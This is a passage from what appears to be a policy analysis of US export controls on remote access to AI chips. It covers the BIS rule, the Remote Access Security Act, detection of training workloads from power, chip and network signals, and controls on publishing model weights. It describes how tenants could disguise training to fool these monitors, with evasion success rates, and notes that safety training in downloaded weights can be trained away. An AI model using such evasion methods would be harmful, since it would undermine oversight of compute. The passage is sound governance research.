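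The summary and opening explanation do not mention hosted inference in the usual commercial sense, where a provider runs its own model and a Chinese company pays for API calls. That customer receives outputs and cannot choose what program the chips run, so it has arguably bought the use of a model rather than access to computing power. But the control also covers "indirect access" and computing power supplied "to or for" a company. These phrases are broad and might cover a contract that reserves several hundred chips for one customer's requests. Applying the threshold to ordinary API traffic would be much harder, since one group of chips may handle requests from hundreds of customers in the same second.

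A data centre that was already supplying more than the threshold to companies from D:5 countries or Macau before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive, but less serious for one willing to rent out its existing chips until they wear out.

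### Making access itself controllable

Congress has been considering a more direct approach in H.R. 2683, a revised Remote Access Security Act that the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill covers foreign persons' access to US-controlled items over networks, including the internet and cloud services, and would let the Commerce Secretary define further forms of access by regulation. If the bill became law, BIS could regulate such access in the same way as an in-country transfer.

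The Act would expand BIS's authority, but BIS would still have to decide which access needed a licence, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The Act alone would therefore not stop any rentals. However, BIS could require the company providing access to obtain a licence, without having to show that the chip had been exported or transferred.

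This would matter most inside the United States. If a company from Shenzhen rents chips in Virginia, nobody has exported the chips, and "in-country transfer" covers only changes within a foreign country. Section 744.24 therefore appears not to cover that rental, and BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers". It would be odd if the rule drove Chinese customers from Norwegian data centres to American ones. US courts can easily reach an operator located in the United States, but the customer can take a trained model home from either country.

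The Senate's version, S. 3519, covers fewer items and fewer parties than the House's. It defines remote access as access to items on the Commerce Control List by a "foreign person of concern" through a cloud infrastructure service. That term covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered in those countries, and persons subject to their jurisdiction. It also extends to Hong Kong and Macau.

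IAPS supports the bill but objects to its definition of a cloud infrastructure service, which includes only infrastructure as a service. The objection depends on the usual division of cloud computing into three kinds:

| Kind of service | What the customer gets | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (IaaS) | Machines on which to install its own software | Renting a cluster and running one's own training program |
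| Platform (PaaS) | An environment that the provider manages | Uploading data and a model design to a managed training service |
| Software (SaaS) | A finished program | Using a hosted chatbot |

If the Senate bill barred a company from renting machines, the company could still train the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. IAPS therefore wants the definition to include platforms, particularly any managed service on which a customer can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. This seems right, because the reasons for restricting access to the chips apply however convenient the provider's tools are.

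Covering software as a service would be a much larger step. IAPS thinks the House text already appears to do so, which could give BIS clear authority over access to US AI models as well as computing power. IAPS does not reject that outcome, but it asks Congress to set careful limits. Congress would also have to decide whether a bill covers only AI chips and computers, everything on the Commerce Control List, or everything subject to the EAR, which includes many ordinary goods and programs that are not on the list. IAPS prefers covering everything on the Commerce Control List.

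According to IAPS, the Senate definition also lacks the ultimate-parent test. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group is not located in China, and whether it is headquartered there or subject to Chinese jurisdiction could be disputed. BIS would probably want to settle that question before replacing its own rule with the Act.

The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote. IAPS was still urging changes to the Senate text in the summer of 2026, and neither version had become law when BIS issued the November rule.

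### Authority, past rentals and lost business

An affected company could cite the bill to question BIS's authority to control remote access under its rule, since BIS would not need a new law if it already had that power. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before the rule came out, IAPS understood BIS's position to be that its powers did not extend to cloud services.

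BIS can argue that it has not regulated the service. It has long required licences for items because of how they will be used, and it calls the new control "a logical extension" of its existing ones. This argument is good for a chip that has not yet left the seller. It is weaker for the Norwegian firm, which signs a new contract without moving its chips, though BIS's definition of a transfer does include a change of use. It is weakest for a rental that began before the rule, because nothing has changed. That may be why BIS threatens those data centres with restrictions on future exports. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Such support may discourage a legal challenge, but it cannot give BIS a power that the statute does not.

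Whether some earlier rentals were lawful is also disputed. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of past data-centre projects that companies from D:5 countries or Macau used remotely. Wiley Rein thinks that, before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a fair complaint if BIS now treats the same conduct as a violation.

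This defence would be weaker for some past projects. The older rules required a licence to supply advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries. If an operator bought a thousand chips at the request of one Chinese customer, installed them to its specifications and gave it exclusive use for their whole working life, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer from the beginning. BIS would find it much harder to argue this about a general cloud provider that rented spare machines to whoever asked. The advisory opinions also allow for this distinction, since BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations.

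Companies had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, although advance notice could have let customers rush to have chips delivered before it applied. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, only four weeks before the deadline for existing services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The outside drafting may help explain why basic matters, such as adding customers, remain unclear.

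The types of expenses cloud companies would face are easier to predict than the total. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expects providers to need more thorough background checks, customer verification and records of individual transactions. This should be manageable for a customer renting 300 GB300s, since the hardware is worth more than $13 million and a provider would want to know who was paying for it anyway. The burden grows if small customers count towards a common total. A provider would then need to know the ultimate parent of a company renting just four chips, because enough such customers could together exceed the limit. BIS could remove much of this burden by ignoring small rentals, but it would then have to watch for customers who split their orders.

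One version of the objection about lost business is that customers will move from American cloud companies to foreign ones. The November rule largely prevents this where the foreign companies use US-controlled chips, since an operator in Norway or the United Arab Emirates needs the same licence as an American operator there. That reach also makes the approach unpopular abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reports that foreign governments and industry groups are wary of the bill's sweeping authority over a cross-border service.

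The other possibility, more troubling for the United States, is that Chinese customers turn to chips that US law does not reach, and their spending helps Chinese manufacturers improve them. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* raised a broader concern about the 2024 bill, arguing that it would probably limit American innovation as well as foreign military development. How much business would move depends on how many competitive chips Chinese factories can produce. If they are already selling everything they make, Chinese companies that lose access to rented US chips will mostly have less computing power for a while. If the factories have spare capacity, the rule will increase their sales.

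Renting also gives the United States influence that it would lose if those customers switched. An operator can suspend a tenant, and a licence can require the operator to report what the tenant does. A regulator could use those powers to permit harmless work and stop the rest, which would have fewer drawbacks than excluding a customer altogether. Such licences would be much more useful if the operator could tell a large training run from a recommender or a chatbot without relying on the tenant's word.

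## Telling a training job from other computing

A data centre operator knows how many chips a tenant has rented and for how long, so it can calculate the largest training run the tenant could have completed. To find out whether the tenant trained anything, the operator needs other evidence, such as power use and network traffic, and the tenant may have reasons to disguise both.

### Speed and total

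A rule can limit how fast a customer is able to compute, or how much computation goes into one model. Speed is a capacity, measured in operations per second. The total is cumulative training compute, measured in FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, connect the two:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

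Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a program achieves. For language models it is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because parts of each chip are idle at times until data arrives from memory or an earlier calculation finishes.

The limit in section 744.24, 12,000,000 TPP, is a capacity. Dividing it by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17, which is about the peak speed of 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching the European threshold would take

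10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days

The table gives the same calculation for other cases, all at 40 per cent. The last row shows the size at which Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required US companies to report a computing cluster.

| Cluster | Peak FLOP per second | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP, 16-bit numbers | 7.5 × 10^17 | about 1 year | 10.6 years |
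| 12,000,000 TPP, 8-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10^18 | about 6 months | 5.3 years |
| Reporting size in the 2023 order | 10^20 | 3 days | 29 days |

A tenant can therefore exceed the BIS limit and still fall far short of 10^26 FLOP in a useful time. A tenant just under the limit could also pass 10^25 FLOP given enough time, but few developers would wait that long. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months and doubt that runs will ever last more than a year, so a low limit on speed also loosely restricts total computation.

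The first two rows assume a chip like the H100, whose TPP is the same at 16 bits as at 8. The GB300's TPP rating comes from its 4-bit speed. The Singaporean company's 300 GB300s are therefore rated at 18 million TPP, but at 16 bits they are only as fast as 760 H100s, which are rated at 12 million.

Someone who knows the model's design can estimate the total another way, even before training starts:

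training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask developers for both the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate, since a large discrepancy would suggest a false report. A cloud company can normally make only the hardware estimate, because it doesn't know what its customer is training.

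### Why the thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26

Erben and colleagues think EU legislators probably chose 10^25 FLOP to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Models don't change in any particular way at that amount of computation. Legislators using the same reasoning would arrive at a higher figure each year, because the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold annually between 2018 and 2024, or about tenfold every year and a half.

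By 2025 Erben and colleagues were recommending 10^26, the figure in the US order. They thought the lower threshold of 10^25 would catch too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and that a regulator could do more good by examining the 10 to 20 most advanced ones. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which would make it hard for an agency to plan its staffing.

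There is also an argument for lowering the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed number. A regulator would raise the threshold to keep pace with the leading developers, or lower it to catch every model with a certain ability. Erben and colleagues prefer to keep pace with the leaders. That seems right for a threshold that somebody must apply before the model exists, but the regulator would then need another test for dangerous models trained with little computation.

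The EU also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this amount of compute is typical for models with a billion parameters trained on large datasets.

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers record a good deal about their customers' computing without opening any files. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) assessed how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record. Names and payment details are fairly easy to fake. Records of which machines a customer had, and for how many hours, are very hard to fake because the provider assigns the machines. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines, and some measure how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer can alter those readings by changing its program, though this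 would probably slow the program down.

Cloud providers usually can't see a customer's code, data or training settings, so they don't know which model is running or what it is for. Managed training services are an exception, because the provider supplies the training program and knows when a customer uses it.

The invoice alone is sometimes enough to rule out a training run above a given size. If the Singaporean company ran its 300 GB300s at full 16-bit speed for 120 days without a pause, they would perform 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is less than 10^25. With 4-bit numbers, however, the maximum is six times as high, about 4.7 × 10^25, so the invoice can't rule out a run of 10^25. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. It gives an upper limit on the operations in any single job, whether or not the job is training.

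Workload classification means trying to identify what kind of job the chips ran. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot's servers, by contrast, exchange messages with users all day. These differences should make the very largest runs easy to recognise, but the November rule applies to rentals of a few hundred chips, where size alone is much weaker evidence of the kind of job.

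Executive Order 14110 called for US cloud providers to identify any foreign person training a highly capable model on their machines and report the training to the Commerce Secretary. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the reporting duty never took effect. BIS's unenforced diffusion framework, published that same month, listed warning signs for cloud companies training models for foreign-owned customers, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*.

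Heim and colleagues thought identity checks were feasible for the small number of customers who rent computing power at large scale. Reporting those customers' training runs would have been harder, because an identity check doesn't show what a customer is running.

### Experiments with network, chip and power signals

Network traffic records can show which chips are working on the same training job, because chips training one model exchange results constantly and have no reason to communicate with chips training another. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) used this to sort 2,880 chips on a commercial training platform into 19 jobs from one minute of records, and the users confirmed the result. The method can also time each training step, so a provider could use it to estimate the size of a run. But every job on the platform was a training job, so the experiment doesn't show that the method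 can distinguish training from other computing.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 kinds of work on nine models of Nvidia chip and took nine readings a second from the chips' built-in sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. A classifier trained on these readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. If that error rate held for whole jobs, a data centre running 1,000 jobs, of which 20 were training, would get about 30 false alarms along with 20 correct ones.

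Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The disguises that were hardest to detect came from evaders who had studied the previous classifier. One such disguise ran a copy of that classifier and switched to other work whenever the copy's output pointed towards training. The best of these methods escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on, and between 43 and 87 per cent of runs that used comparable but unfamiliar ones. Jobs spread over several chips were much harder to hide, with at least 99.6 per cent detected. That is encouraging because any run a regulator cares about will use many chips, although the largest machines tested had only eight.

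A provider can trust these readings when a tenant is cheating, because the provider controls the machine. But a provider that wants to hide a tenant's work from BIS could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, in tests with language models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training is a dip in power use when the program updates the weights, because the chip is then mostly moving data.

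Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. Three failed almost completely. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. The classifier caught this mixture only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until they added a rule to detect the dip, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. All the tests were on a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to attach the probe.

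A meter on a building's main supply would be much less intrusive. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this and found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. With a check every five minutes, that rate would produce about three false alarms a day, so they also combined evidence over longer periods. The best disguise they found varied the amount of work in each training step. With a day's evidence, their method detected 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with false alarms on about one day in 700. In a small test, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model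 to the same standard.

If that cost holds for large models, it would deter most developers. But the meter detects a rhythm, and ordinary inference can have one too, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the rhythm, and an operator might install them anyway to protect the electricity grid.

### Recognising permitted work

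The classifiers are trained to recognise forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that many simple versions of this would work, because a developer might need to slow its training by only 20 per cent to make it look like inference. They described an alternative in which an inspector records the power use of approved work and later investigates anything that departs from that record, so a developer trying to cheat would have to imitate the power use of one particular program.

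Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a small language model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including disguised training, though it had been given no examples of either. When training alternated with permitted inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 760 chips with such monitors would produce about 86 false alarms an hour.

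The method depends on a recording that contains only the approved program. Kimpson set the alarm level so that about 5 per cent of the approved recordings would exceed it. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 used to set that level brought training to just over 5 per cent of the sample, which raised the alarm level enough that the monitor missed one hidden run entirely. The monitor still appeared to work well because it raised no alarms on permitted work. An inspector would have to make sure that the tenant ran only the approved program during the recording, which is difficult without seeing the program.

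### Jobs that are partly training

Some jobs would be hard to classify even with a perfect reading of the signals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as producing one, so if the developer generates ten answers for every one it trains on, 77 per cent of the operations are inference. The developer may also run the two stages on different chips, and most of the chips would then appear to be serving a chatbot.

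Synthetic data is harder to classify. A developer may have one model write text and later train another on it. Writing the text is ordinary inference, and its power use and traffic don't show whether the text will be used for training. Erben and colleagues would leave this computation out of the training total, partly because the developer could use the same text to train any number of models. They would include supporting calculations that are useful only to the model in training. But the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model before release, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines count it. A cloud company could not be expected to add up that computation, though a developer can do so from its own records.

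Fine-tuning is training, but it can use very little compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of fine-tuning on a 405-billion-parameter model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model. That round still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Kimpson and colleagues note that a permitted fine-tuning job would set off their detector, and that power use only weakly indicates how large a run is. Enforcing a rule that allowed fine-tuning but restricted large training runs would therefore require tracking how much compute a job used, as well as identifying it as training.

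A developer can also divide a run over time, for example by training for two months with one provider, saving the weights, and continuing for two months with another. Each provider would see only half the total computation. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. They suggest that providers track speed as well as totals, since each would still see a customer using enough chips for a reportable run. One advantage of the BIS limit is that it's based on speed, so splitting a job into successive rentals doesn't avoid it if each rental exceeds 12 million TPP.

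These cases will probably become more common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as inference and fine-tuning become more powerful, the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

### Checking a recommender exemption

To apply the exception for commercial recommender systems in section 744.24, a detector would have to tell a recommender from a language model. An online shop's recommender has to learn from what customers buy, and the shop will probably retrain it often. A detector that only separates training from inference would flag this lawful work and let a chatbot through. None of the experiments above was designed to tell the two kinds of model apart.

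Telling a shop's recommender from a language model may be possible in some cases. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up stored numbers for each user and product, which uses a chip's memory more heavily than its arithmetic units. But newer ones use much the same design as language models. Kimpson's approach looks more promising, because the operator would only need to check that the shop was still running the program it declared. The shop would need a new recording whenever it substantially changed its recommender, and someone would have to confirm that the recorded program really was a recommender.

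Some recent chips can produce a signed statement about the program they are running without revealing its data. Heim and colleagues thought this might eventually let customers prove facts about their work, although nobody had fully tested it in commercial use. An inspector could examine the recommender's code once, and the operator could then accept only chips whose signed statements matched that code. This would be far stronger evidence than a power reading, but a Chinese retailer may not want to show its code to an inspector to satisfy a US regulator.

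Until something like that is available, an operator could cap the size of exempt rentals and look for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared business. A shop's recommender should be busy when people are shopping and constantly exchange small messages with the shop's website. Several weeks of steady full load with almost no outside traffic, or a transfer of several terabytes at the end, would be a reason to ask questions. Providers meter outgoing data, so they would notice the transfer, but they could not tell from its size whether the file contained a language model or sales records.

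## Transferring and publishing model weights

Rules about cloud rentals stop applying to a finished model once the tenant has moved it out of the data centre. Rules about weights cover what happens to the file next, including whether its owner may send it to a customer abroad or publish it.

### What a download hands over

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up

10^12 × 8 bits = 8 × 10^12 bits = 1 terabyte

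A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second moves it in

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. Kimi K3, at 5.6 terabytes, would take about 75 minutes. Moving hardware is a different kind of job. Ten thousand GB300s, in racks of 72 that weigh roughly 1.4 tonnes each, come to about 139 racks and nearly 200 tonnes of equipment, which somebody has to load, declare to customs and install.

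Further copies of the weights are exact and cost almost nothing, and anyone who receives one can run it on fairly few chips without the developer's help. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model just fits on four, though an operator would more likely use eight. Eight GB300s have a combined TPP of 480,000, which is 4 per cent of the 12 million at which the November rule on remote access begins to apply. The rule would limit a Chinese company that wanted to serve a downloaded model to millions of people, but it would do almost nothing to stop one from renting enough chips to run a single copy for its own use.

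The holder can also alter the model. BIS pointed out in 2025 that developers of the most advanced models usually add safeguards against helping with tasks such as making weapons, and that these are easier to remove with access to the weights. Some safeguards are tendencies to refuse that the developer has trained into the model, and more training can weaken them. Others are separate programs that check requests and answers on the provider's machines and aren't included in the weights file.

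Nobody can recall a published model. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can correct it for every customer at once. If it has published the weights, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch. A developer that gave the weights to a single business partner could seek a court order to delete them, but it would still depend on the partner's word that no copy remained.

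Users benefit from this irreversibility because a model they have downloaded keeps working, whereas a hosted model can disappear because the provider loses interest or a government intervenes, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

### A licence for closed weights

ECCN 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025, was the first US export control on model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for ability. It chose that threshold because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have been ineffective.

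The control required a licence for every destination, but a licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or in any of 18 other places, including Norway, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions, and could keep them anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. The Seattle developer could therefore have sent its model to its own data centre in Japan. It would have needed a licence to send the model to a bank headquartered in Brazil, and BIS would presumably have refused it.

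BIS restricted chips much less. The same framework gave most countries an allowance of computing power and presumed approval until they had used it up. This difference makes sense because a country that gets half the chips it wants still gets half the computing power it wants, but there is no way to send half a model. BIS also worried that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep all the model's abilities permanently, and that further copying would be hard to prevent.

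The control also covered models trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to US export rules, so training in Norway would not have exempted the Seattle developer or a French laboratory using the same data centre. It exempted most deemed exports to employees of firms headquartered in the United States or the 18 places. Without that exemption, an American laboratory might have needed a licence to give some of its own engineers access to the weights.

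The count towards 10^26 operations included fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting and curating data. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished synthetic data from a single model, the developer also had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the generating model's weights were unpublished, the operations spent training that model.

Suppose a developer trains model B with 6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from model A, which is closed. Training A took 7 × 10^25 operations and generating the text took 10^24. The total for B is

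6 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 + 0.1 × 10^25 = 1.31 × 10^26

B would have needed a licence even though neither training run reached the threshold. If A's weights had been public, the total would have been only 6.1 × 10^25. The rule was a sensible way to count abilities that one model acquires from another, but it would have been hard to apply to a developer that distilled a competitor's closed model, because competitors rarely disclose how much computation they used.

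### A threshold that rises with open models

The control did not apply to published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It said these models help, for example, small research groups studying safety, small companies making translation software, and governments that want to examine a model themselves. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

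A second exclusion, in Note 2 to the entry, covered closed models no better than what anyone could download. Officials would identify the most capable published model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable one by the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that were exempt. An estimate of 3 × 10^26, for example, would raise the effective threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. The threshold would rise whenever somebody published a better model, but it was not supposed to fall as training methods improved, because BIS wanted exporters to have a figure they could rely on.

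This makes sense, because a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. But it also let foreign companies influence the US threshold, since the best published model could come from anywhere. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open models, most of which are Chinese. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap in general ability were similar, and open and closed developers used about the same amount of computation, 4E091 would have restricted a leading American model for perhaps half a year.

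The estimate could also have exempted the wrong models. BIS described the exclusion as covering models less powerful than the best open one, but the note compared models by their training operations. A company with better unpublished training methods might have produced a more powerful model with fewer operations, and BIS acknowledged in the same document that closed developers have such methods. A combination of general benchmarks could also miss a model that was mediocre overall but exceptionally good at something like designing viruses.

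### Models derived from open ones

Many companies download an open model, train it further on their own data and don't publish the new weights, which therefore need a separate rule. Note 1 to the entry left such a model uncontrolled unless the further training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 per cent of the figure from Note 2.

If a company takes an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, well over the main threshold. But the company needs no licence, because the further training is below the allowance of 2.5 × 10^25, which the 25 per cent test can only increase.

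It would be easy to take 25 per cent of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations that went into the original model. The percentage applies instead to the estimate for matching the best published model, which could be a different one. The allowance varies with that estimate:

| Operations needed to match the best published model | 25 per cent of that | Further training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
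| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |

In the last case, the company wouldn't need Note 1, because its total of 1.4 × 10^26 would be below the Note 2 figure.

The document was also inconsistent about the fixed allowance, which was 2.5 × 10^25 in the text of the rule but 2 × 10^25 in BIS's explanation of it. The company in the example is within both limits, though it uses all of the smaller one. A company that used 2.2 × 10^25 might have had to rely on the usual principle that the text of a regulation prevails over the agency's explanation.

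Either figure is very large. A company could have repeated the round of fine-tuning in Erben and colleagues' example about 50,000 times within the allowance. Removing safeguards, the most worrying kind of change, may take less than one such round, so the test did nothing to restrict it. But a licence requirement for the American version would have protected very little, because anyone abroad could download the same open model and make the same change.

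### What covers weights now

Companies were due to start complying with the framework on 15 May 2025, but the Under Secretary of Commerce, Jeffery Kessler, instructed officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule of November 2026 then removed 4E091 from the control list, as Morrison Foerster report. There is therefore no experience to show whether laboratories could have met the security conditions, or whether BIS could have kept the Note 2 figure up to date.

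Export law still applies to unpublished weights that are subject to the EAR. Without their own entry on the control list, they would ordinarily fall into EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the EAR but not listed. Most EAR99 items can go to most countries without a licence, but exporters need one for embargoed destinations such as Iran and North Korea, for parties on the Entity List, and for certain end uses, including weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The government can also tell a single company that it needs a licence, as it told Anthropic in June 2026.

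An American developer probably needs no licence to send its best closed weights to an ordinary commercial customer in Shenzhen, if no listed party or forbidden use is involved and BIS has not told it that it needs one. It would need a licence to send the same customer a single H100. American developers withhold their weights mainly for commercial reasons, because a company that earns its money from API calls doesn't want a competitor to have the model. Foreign laboratories have even more freedom, since the special rule for models trained abroad on US-controlled chips depended on 4E091 and can't apply without it.

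### Publishing to everyone

The exclusion for published weights followed a general rule in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under section 734.7, unclassified software or technology is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. This can be through libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone may buy, or a public website. Published material is generally outside the EAR, whatever it contains.

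Under 4E091, the Seattle developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to the Brazilian bank, but not to publish them on a website where anyone, including the bank, could download them. BIS could tolerate this partly because a developer that published its weights to avoid needing a licence would be giving away what BIS called potentially the most valuable part of the system.

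Transferring model weights and publishing them call for different kinds of rules. When a developer sends weights to a named recipient, officials can ask who the recipient is and how it will protect the file, and they can forbid it to pass the file on. Publication has no specific recipient to investigate, and conditions on later use are hard to enforce against people nobody has identified. A licence to publish could therefore settle only whether the model should be available to everyone. Officials would need to judge the model's abilities before release, because they could not reverse the decision afterwards.

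Some releases fall between private transfer and publication. A developer might make people fill in a form and accept terms before they can download a model. If anyone can do this and then share the file, the weights are probably published, even if the terms forbid certain uses. If the developer approves each applicant and bars them from sharing, it is making many private transfers. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy the core of open access, because developers would have to check who their customers were, and would do little about misuse at home.

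BIS has already narrowed the meaning of "published" twice and could do so again. Published encryption software stays subject to the EAR unless its source code is also public and the publisher has met certain conditions, which can include notifying the government. Files for making guns stay subject to the EAR if someone posts them in a form that is ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The gun rule is the closer precedent for weights, because BIS left ordinary gun drawings alone and kept control of files that a machine can use directly. It could similarly distinguish research papers, which explain how a model works, from weights, which a computer uses to run the model.

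### Code, weights and free speech

Any such rule would probably be challenged in court, as the encryption rules were in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper about it. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

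The panel objected mainly to officials' broad discretion. The rules set few limits on the grounds for refusing a licence, an application could go to the president with no deadline, and applicants had no meaningful way to challenge a refusal in court. But the judges also called their ruling narrow and said that much software is surely not expressive. The full court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not a binding precedent.

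*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding, but only in the states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing code, but said that an electronic version could need a licence. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes machines do things, the court said, the government may restrict it to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, if the restriction goes no further than necessary. The rules had changed in the meantime, so the court sent the case back to the lower court.

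The control list still contains the government's side of this argument, in a note to the entry for encryption software, which BIS reprinted in 2025. According to the note, the software is controlled "because of its functional capacity" and not for any informational value.

That argument is stronger for weights than it was for Snuffle. As Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function primarily as instructions for machines. A cryptographer could learn from reading Bernstein's program, but nobody would learn anything from reading a trillion weights. Researchers do use other programs to study weights and find out how models work, so publishing them has some scientific value as communication, but that isn't the main reason most people download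 them.

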